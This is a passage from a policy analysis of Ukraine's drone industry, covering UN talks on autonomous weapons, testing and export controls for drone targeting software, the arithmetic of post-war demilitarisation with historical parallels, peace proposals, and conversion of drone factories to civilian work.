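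The parties instead gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument, and will decide afterwards whether it will be binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Jurist attributes the failure to opposition from major military powers, including Russia and the United States, which preferred voluntary norms. The Guardian attributes it to objections Russia raised on the final night.

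Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), while the Red Cross regretted it. The new mandate goes further than an agreement to keep talking, because the group now has to draft an instrument and has an agreed text to start from. But Russia and the United States can still block a binding version in 2028. An autonomy module that changes every four weeks will go through another 26 versions before the mandate ends.

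### Does having hundreds of makers defeat standards?

No treaty is expected before 2029, so any binding standard for Ukraine's drones will have to come from Kyiv or its customers. Some argue that Kyiv cannot enforce one, because makers compete on speed and have a reason to skip tests that their rivals skip, and because nobody can inspect every version.

Competition pushes makers to test for reliability and user safety, because a brigade whose drones crash or injure its soldiers will complain and buy from someone else. Both can therefore improve without much inspection, provided that buyers notice the faults and have another supplier. Competition does little to protect lawfulness and human control, the properties that codification leaves out, because the people who live near the front are not the customers. If a drone strikes a family's van by mistake, the maker may lose no orders, and the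 family may never learn whose software controlled it.

Inspectors could also influence makers by testing only a sample of versions. If they tested a random 10% of the 6,500 versions released each year, or 650, a maker whose 13 annual versions all failed the standard would have a 75% chance of being caught at least once (1 − 0.9^13). If they tested only 5%, the chance would be 49%. The threat of losing state orders could then make complying cheaper than ignoring the standard. Random checks would be less effective against a single bad update from an otherwise careful maker, because inspectors testing 10% of versions would have a 90% chance of missing it.

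The history of codification does not fit the argument very well either. The ministry deliberately gave up its approval of specifications to get new drones to the front faster. Decentralisation contributed to that decision by making the old checks slow and expensive, but the government could have dropped them for ordinary FPVs and kept them for drones that select their own targets. Slow checks can also lead to deaths if soldiers have to wait for a drone that works against the latest jamming. That is a good reason to make tests quick, but a much weaker reason to have no independent test of target selection.

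### Whether Ukraine uses its levers

The state has the most influence over drone makers as a buyer, because it could refuse to buy a drone whose software had failed an independent test. At present it uses this influence mainly to reward combat results, and it accepts the maker's certificate as proof of quality.

Even a strict buyer's standards would not cover drones supplied by charities and brigade workshops, or changes that units make after delivery. Replacing a video transmitter hardly affects human control, but adding a module can change whether a person selects the target. A standard would therefore have to cover both the drone that leaves the factory and any such module added later.

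It is better to test software at the module makers, because one firm's software can end up in dozens of manufacturers' drones. The ministry already approves some modules as separate products, so it could demand more of them than of an airframe. It would still have to check that a module works in the drone it is installed in, since a different camera angle or a faster drone can make good software perform badly. Firms that write their own code or adapt free software would need separate tests.

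The shared data platforms offer the cheapest test. Because developers train their models inside Avengers Labs, the ministry could keep some labelled flights secret, so that makers could not tune their models to them, and run each finished model on those flights before releasing it. The ministry could measure false alarms as well as detections, and include civilian vehicles, which are scarce in front-line footage. Agreements with users could make a passing score a condition of release.

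There is no sign that Ukraine requires drone AI models to pass a test with public scores. The published conditions for Avengers Labs cover a firm's ownership, its place in the defence market and its handling of data. The OECD's *Ukraine Grants Defense Firms Access to AI Platform for Autonomous Military Drones*, a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, classes the platform's opening as a hazard, but it describes no actual harm and mentions no test that a model has to pass. The ministry may run such tests privately, but keeping the scores private would make the tests much less useful, because makers compete harder on a score that buyers can see.

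### What would survive exports

Exports would weaken the state's position as the main buyer. By 18 June 2026, 27 countries were taking part in Ukraine's Drone Deal initiative, 12 of them outside NATO, according to Janes. Fast-track exports require codification, so the ministry's approval also serves as a recommendation to foreign buyers, even though its approval of a drone is now based largely on what the manufacturer declares.

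The export permit could replace some of the lost leverage, but none of the grounds for withholding it concerns false alarms or who selects the target. Ukraine's military needs, international obligations, or objections from the security or intelligence services can trigger an extra review, according to Sayenko Kharenko. An exporter can overcome a refusal based on military need by guaranteeing in writing to supply Ukraine, according to the law firm CMS. A future treaty on autonomous weapons could count as an international obligation, so the legal mechanism for such a control already exists.

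Some foreign buyers would demand more than Kyiv does. Britain and Denmark must conduct their own Article 36 reviews when they acquire a weapon, and an autonomous drone for the Pentagon would come under the American directive. A maker that builds a thorough test record for such a customer could also use it for Ukrainian orders at little extra cost. Other buyers may ask only about price and hit rate, and the maker can sell them a version with different settings.

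The data platforms would keep their influence for as long as foreign users want fresh footage and new models. A test before release would also cover exports, since a buyer in Riyadh would receive the same model file that passed in Kyiv. The model's accuracy could change with the surroundings, however, so the buyer would have to test it again at home. Human control would be the hardest standard to export. Kyiv could require makers to disable target selection in drones sold abroad, but a buyer that had also obtained the source code could switch it back on.

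## Demilitarisation after a war of cheap robots

A peace agreement meant to shrink the drone industry might have little lasting effect, because makers could quickly rebuild much of what they had given up.

Demilitarisation is the reduction of weapons, forces or arms-making capacity after a war, by agreement or by falling demand. It can have four aims:

- limiting forces by treaty, with a cap on soldiers or on certain weapons
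- collecting surplus weapons, to store or destroy them
- converting factories to civilian work
- limiting what people know how to do, usually by giving weapon-makers and fighters other jobs

A treaty can limit soldiers and long-range drones about as well as it can limit tanks, because armies keep lists of their soldiers and a few large plants build most of the long-range drones. It can do much less to limit FPVs. Collecting surplus drones is less urgent than collecting rifles, since a rifle still fires after 50 years, while jammers may defeat an FPV's radio within six months. Drone factories can easily switch to civilian work and back. Skills are the hardest to limit because nobody can collect them.

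### Six weeks to a million drones

Suppose a peace agreement allowed Ukraine to keep one million FPVs. Starting with none, its makers could build that many in about six weeks at the official capacity of 8 million a year.

In general, if the cap is *S* drones, the industry's full capacity is *C* drones a year and a share *k* of that capacity still works, the time in months is

*t* = 12*S* / (*kC*).

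| Capacity still working | FPVs a month | Time to build one million |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million a year, the official figure | 667,000 | six weeks |
| 3 million a year, the rate of deliveries in 2025 | 250,000 | 4 months |
| 800,000 a year, a tenth of the official figure | 67,000 | 15 months |

The six-week estimate is probably too short, since the capacity figure is on the high side and an idle factory would first have to rehire staff and order motors, many of them from China. If that took three months, the total would be four and a half months, which is still very little warning for a neighbour.

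Negotiators can also use the formula to calculate the capacity limit a treaty would need. To guarantee a year's warning before Ukraine could build a million FPVs, they would have to limit its capacity to a million a year, which means closing seven-eighths of the capacity the government says it has.

Limits on stocks also do little without limits on capacity, because a peacetime army would not want large stocks anyway. FPVs go out of date and their batteries age, so a sensible army would store relatively few and pay to keep factories, engineers and parts ready. It could obey the cap for years and still be able to exceed it within a few weeks. It could exceed a cap on long-range drones even sooner. Ukraine was building about 300 a day in August 2026, enough to exceed a cap of 1,000 in four days.

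### What an inspector could count

Counting finished FPV drones is a poor way to verify demilitarisation because they are easy to hide. If each boxed drone takes up 25 litres, a million would fit into about 370 large shipping containers, which an army could scatter across the country.

Inspecting factories would work somewhat better. The National Security and Defense Council says that more than 160 companies make FPVs. If seven of them secretly kept lines that could each build 10,000 a month, together about a tenth of national capacity, inspectors who visited 20 of the 160 at random would have a 61% chance of reaching at least one of the seven. After three such rounds, the chance would be 94%. But inspectors might not recognise a line for attack drones, because it looks much like one for camera drones. They would also miss any workshop that was not on their list.

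Inspectors could watch imports of parts for early signs of mass production. A million quadcopters need four million motors, and a sudden rise in motor imports would be hard to explain by hobby flying. It wouldn't be proof by itself, since farms and delivery firms buy motors too. Explosive charges are better evidence because few civilians need them, although an army may legitimately hold many for other weapons. Inspectors could also check spending. A million FPVs at $400 each cost $400 million, which would have to come from a ministry budget that auditors might be allowed to read.

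Long-range drones are the most practical robots to limit because they need engines, large assembly halls and launch sites. In Ukraine, one company says it accounts for 60% of long-range drone strikes. An agreement that limited production and gave inspectors permanent access to the plants could work reasonably well. Autonomy would be much harder to monitor because it can depend on a software setting.

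### Germany after 1919

The Treaty of Versailles limited Germany's army to 100,000 men. It allowed the army 102,000 rifles and carbines, 1,926 machine guns, and 288 field guns and howitzers, and it banned tanks, submarines and military aircraft. It also limited Germany's capacity to make arms by restricting production to factories the Allies had approved. Allied inspectors stayed until early 1927 and oversaw the destruction of millions of small arms and about 15,000 aircraft.

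Germany evaded the treaty largely by maintaining its military skills abroad. From 1922, a front company in the Netherlands employed German engineers to design submarines for other navies. German airmen trained secretly at Lipetsk in the Soviet Union until 1933. In June 1935, Britain agreed to let Germany have submarines again, and the German navy commissioned its first new one 11 days later.

Germany stayed militarily weak for well over a decade, so this history is weaker evidence that arms limits fail than people often claim. Germany trained a few hundred airmen at Lipetsk, which was useful preparation but did not give it an air force. It began to rearm openly in 1935, eight years after the inspectors had left, when none of the wartime Allies was willing to stop it by force.

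Ukraine's case differs from Germany's in two ways. Germany needed shipyards and years of work to rebuild a navy, whereas a workshop can build FPVs within weeks. Germany had also lost the war, while Russia has not defeated Ukraine, and Ukraine's partners pay for its weapons. The closest parallel is Germany's design work abroad. Ukrainian firms already have foreign plants and partners, so limits on production inside Ukraine would not cover those plants unless the host governments joined the agreement.

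### Soviet weapons and former fighters

After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine inherited arsenals meant for a war with NATO and struggled to pay the soldiers who guarded them. A Ukrainian parliamentary inquiry reportedly found that $32 billion worth of military property had disappeared by 1998, though little public evidence has ever supported that figure. Some individual cases are well established. In 2005 Ukraine's prosecutor general confirmed that smugglers had sold 18 Kh-55 cruise missiles, 12 to Iran and six to China. Destroying the surplus was slow. One NATO-backed programme had a 12-year plan to destroy 1.5 million small arms and 133,000 tonnes of munitions.

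FPV drones would be a smaller problem because they lose their value quickly, but explosive charges, thermal cameras and long-range drones keep theirs for longer. Ukraine has better records and stricter export licensing than it had in the 1990s. But guidance modules are easier to smuggle than cruise missiles, which take an aircraft or a ship to move, because a thief could carry a hundred modules in a suitcase.

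Programmes that disarm and re-employ fighters show that a count of weapons can reveal little. In Liberia, about 103,000 people joined such a programme in 2003 and 2004 but handed in only about 28,000 weapons, or one for every 3.7 people. Many of the participants had probably never fought, and others presumably kept their guns. In Colombia, the UN collected 8,994 weapons in 2017 from the FARC rebels, who had more than 13,000 registered members.

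The economists Christopher Blattman and Jeannie Annan later ran a randomised trial with Liberian former fighters, offering some of them farm training and supplies. The men offered this help spent less time on illegal work and were less interested in fighting as mercenaries in a neighbouring war. Men still expecting a cash payment changed their behaviour most, so the promise of future income seems to have mattered more than the training.

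The finding about income probably applies to drone pilots too, but weapons collection in such programmes does not, because a pilot who hands in a drone keeps the skill and can buy another drone for a few hundred dollars. Unlike most of the fighters in Liberia, Ukraine's pilots belong to a state army that can pay and discipline them. Many of the people with the most useful knowledge are engineers who never fought, so a programme for ex-combatants would not register them.

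### What the peace proposals would limit

Negotiators have mostly argued about the number of soldiers. At talks in Istanbul in 2022, Russia reportedly demanded a cap of 85,000 and Ukraine offered 250,000 (DeCamp, 2026, *Ukraine Wants Western Funding for 800,000-Strong Military for 10 Years After War*). Drafts that the New York Times published in 2024 also limited heavy weapons. Russia wanted to leave Ukraine 342 tanks, and Ukraine wanted 800.

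The American peace plan of November 2025 would have capped Ukraine's army at 600,000 soldiers, when a Ukrainian official put its size at 800,000 to 850,000, according to Axios' *Trump's full 28-point Ukraine-Russia peace plan* (2025). CSIS's *The Unfinished Plan for Peace in Ukraine* puts the army at roughly 880,000 and notes that the plan did not restrict Ukraine's weapons. The European counterproposal also kept a cap on soldiers, according to the Belfer Center, a research institute at Harvard.

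Another, harsher draft from late 2025 would cut Ukraine's army to 400,000 and make the country give up all its long-range weapons, a senior Ukrainian official told the news agency AFP (The Moscow Times, *U.S. Peace Proposal Requires Ukraine to Cede Land*, 2025). A 20-point draft that Zelensky later presented would let Ukraine keep 800,000 soldiers in peacetime, according to Ukrinform's *Draft peace agreement*. That draft also proposed monitoring the front line from space, which could reveal moving columns but not what a workshop in Kyiv was building.

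A cap on soldiers would barely limit a drone force. Grey Dynamics reports that Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces make up 2% of the armed forces and account for 35% of the confirmed destruction. In armed forces of 880,000, that is 17,600 people, few enough to fit even under Russia's cap of 85,000. The total number of drone personnel is higher because ordinary brigades also have drone crews. But a commander who had to shrink the army would probably keep the pilots. Of the terms reported since late 2025, only the ban on long-range weapons would have cut deeply into the drone industry.

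In October 2026 the United States prepared a new four-part package: a ceasefire along the front line, security guarantees, reconstruction and energy agreements, according to NV's *U.S. and Europe draft new four-point Ukraine peace plan* (2026). Meduza's *The U.S. proposes a demilitarized zone in Donbas* (2026), citing The Economist, adds that Ukraine would drop its bid to join NATO in return for investment and European Union membership. A demilitarised zone would keep each side out of range of the other's FPV drones only if it were wider than today's strike zone of up to 20 kilometres, and no realistic width would stop one-way attack drones.

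The November talks in Abu Dhabi produced an agreement to exchange prisoners. They were the first talks between Russia, Ukraine and the United States since early in the year, according to Raufoglu's *Abu Dhabi Talks Advance Diplomacy, Not Peace*. Meduza's *Russia–Ukraine peace talks conclude in Abu Dhabi with prisoner exchange agreement* (2026) reports that the American negotiators concluded that the two sides did not trust each other, although Ukraine suggested that a deal was possible by the New Year. On 3 December a Russian deputy foreign minister, Alexander Grushko, complained that no plan so far included guarantees for the Russian language in Ukraine, protection for what he called the "canonical" church, or the elimination of "Nazism", according to DSnews' *Кремлю не вистачає "три пункти" у пропозиціях щодо припинення війни* (2026). He did not mention limits on arms, but this is weak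 evidence that Russia has dropped its demand for them.

The United States and Ukraine have also proposed limiting how Russia and Ukraine use their weapons. In September 2026 the Kremlin dismissed their proposal for an aerial truce, according to *Kremlin calls energy sector Ukraine's 'Achilles' heel' as it dismisses aerial truce* (Fornusek, 2026). For cheap drones, such a truce would be easier to verify than a cap on stocks, because inspectors would not have to search for hidden workshops. A strike on a power station is obvious, and investigators can often tell from the wreckage who sent the drone. But a truce would leave both arsenals intact, so either side could resume its attacks at short notice.

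### Whose arms, and whose guarantee

Ukraine's government regards its army and arms industry as its best protection against another invasion. In October 2026 Zelensky said that limits on the army were not under discussion and that Russia could not dictate Ukraine's security guarantees (Center for Journalistic Investigations, 2026). He wants to keep 800,000 soldiers if he can pay for them, but would accept fewer if Ukraine joined NATO (24 Kanal, 2026). A senior Ukrainian source told AFP that Kyiv was asking for at least ten years of foreign funding for an army of that size (Вакаренко, 2026). According to Grey Dynamics, Kyiv has deliberately tied its arms makers to Europe's to give Europe an interest in Ukraine's survival.

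Moscow argues that an armed Ukraine linked to NATO threatens Russia. In a memorandum published in June 2025, it demanded permanent neutrality, no foreign troops and strict limits on Ukraine's forces. Averre (2026), in *Putin’s Ukraine peace plan*, finds that the terms Putin gave American envoys in November 2026 resemble those demands. Grushko accused the European Union of risking a global conflict by continuing to arm Kyiv.

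Ukraine's case against one-sided limits is stronger than Russia's case for them. Ukraine had about 250,000 soldiers and very few armed drones when Russia invaded, so being lightly armed did not protect it. None of the reported terms would limit Russia's own production, and Alabuga alone builds more than 66,000 Gerans a year. Russia has reason to worry about a neighbour that could build a million drones within months, but Ukraine has the same reason to worry about Russia. Equal limits on long-range drones would address both countries' fears, because each has refineries, power stations and cities within the other's range. Long-range drones are also the part of the industry that inspectors could check best.

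### When the orders stop

An arms industry can shrink after a war without any treaty. American factories built about 96,000 aircraft in 1944 but fewer than 2,000 military aircraft in 1946, because the government had cancelled its orders.

Ukraine's makers used only 37% of their capacity in 2024, in the middle of the war, according to Grey Dynamics. The firm puts the defence ministry's spending on domestic production in 2025 at $10 billion, with another $6 billion from partner countries. If the partners stopped paying after a ceasefire and the ministry halved its orders, the total would fall by 69%, from $16 billion to $5 billion. Ten years of foreign funding for a large army would reduce that fall, but by how much would depend on the share spent on drones rather than wages.

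Grey Dynamics expects the largest firms to survive on foreign revenue, and regards the volunteer workshops as easy to replace. It worries most about mid-sized firms, which design many of the new drones and depend heavily on state contracts. Many makers have short-term debts, and a firm whose loans fall due a few months after its last order could go bankrupt while its warehouse is still full. Larger companies would buy some of these firms, and the industry might shrink from 160 makers to a few dozen. That would make it easier to inspect but less inventive.

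It would also lose its feedback from the front. After two years of peace, Ukraine might still be able to build a million FPVs in a few months, only to discover that Russian jammers stopped many of them. Counting factories would therefore understate how much falling demand had reduced military power. This would be dangerous for Ukraine if Russia did not cut production too, and the Russian government can keep its plants busy by decree.

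Makers would try to sell abroad, and KSE Institute already advises investors to prepare for post-war exports. It puts Ukraine's drone output in 2025 at $6.3 billion, so a 69% fall would cost makers about $4.3 billion a year. That is almost twice the 2025 exports of Turkey's Baykar, the largest exporter of armed drones, which Grey Dynamics puts at $2.2 billion. To replace the lost sales, Ukraine's makers would put heavy pressure on Kyiv to license sales to buyers it now refuses, so falling demand in Ukraine could lead to more weapons in other countries.

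### Demining, farming and leftover drones

Civilian work could replace part of the lost demand. KSE sees demining as a promising market for ground robots. Supply robots, which made up 61% of the ground-robot market in 2025, could also carry loads on building sites. The World Bank and its partners estimate that clearing Ukraine's mines and unexploded shells would cost roughly $30 billion over ten years. If a third of that were spent on machines, it would be $1 billion a year, about a sixth of the drone industry's output in 2025. Little of it would go to FPV makers, because deminers need reusable robots and survey drones.

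Farm and camera drones are a more obvious product for FPV factories, but the competition is strong. According to CSIS, the Chinese company DJI has 80% of the world's consumer drone market. A Ukrainian maker would probably need customers who refuse to buy Chinese drones, such as European police forces and power companies.

Converting drone factories to civilian production would also do little to disarm Ukraine. Fighters in Myanmar turned farm drones into bombers, and a factory that makes farm drones keeps the workers, suppliers and test equipment it would need to make military ones. CSIS suggests that if a peace agreement restricted military production, Ukraine's partners could present their support as help for civilian drones, including FPVs that watch the ceasefire line. That might be legal, but Russia would have good reason to see it as a way around the agreement. Negotiators could reduce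 the problem by including civilian production lines in the limits on capacity, but Ukraine would then have to restrict an industry it needs for its recovery.

Skilled workers may switch to other work more easily than the factories can. KSE estimates that recovery and defence together could be worth $690 billion in the ten years after the fighting, and reconstruction will need programmers and electronics engineers. Those who stay in the arms trade may move abroad for work. In the 1990s, the United States, Europe and others tried to prevent this among former Soviet weapons scientists by setting up centres in Moscow and Kyiv that paid them to do civilian research. When Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed about 600 Russian scientists, roughly a fifth said they would consider working in countries such as North Korea or Iran. Scientists with Western grants were less willing to go.

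Grants of that kind could help in Ukraine, but they would have to reach a much larger and less visible group. A drone engineer can build a weapon with a workbench and parts from a shop, without the government laboratory that a nuclear physicist usually needs. A sensible programme would start with the people who write and adapt guidance software, because there are fewer of them than pilots or assemblers and their work is harder to replace.

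The state would need to act faster on unsold drones. If orders stopped suddenly and left makers with two months of production at the 2025 rate, they would hold 500,000 FPVs worth about $200 million. The state could buy them all for about 3% of the value of the drone industry's 2025 output, then keep some for training and strip the rest for motors and cameras. If it waited, creditors would begin selling the stock of bankrupt firms, and customs officers might mistake unarmed attack FPVs for hobby drones.
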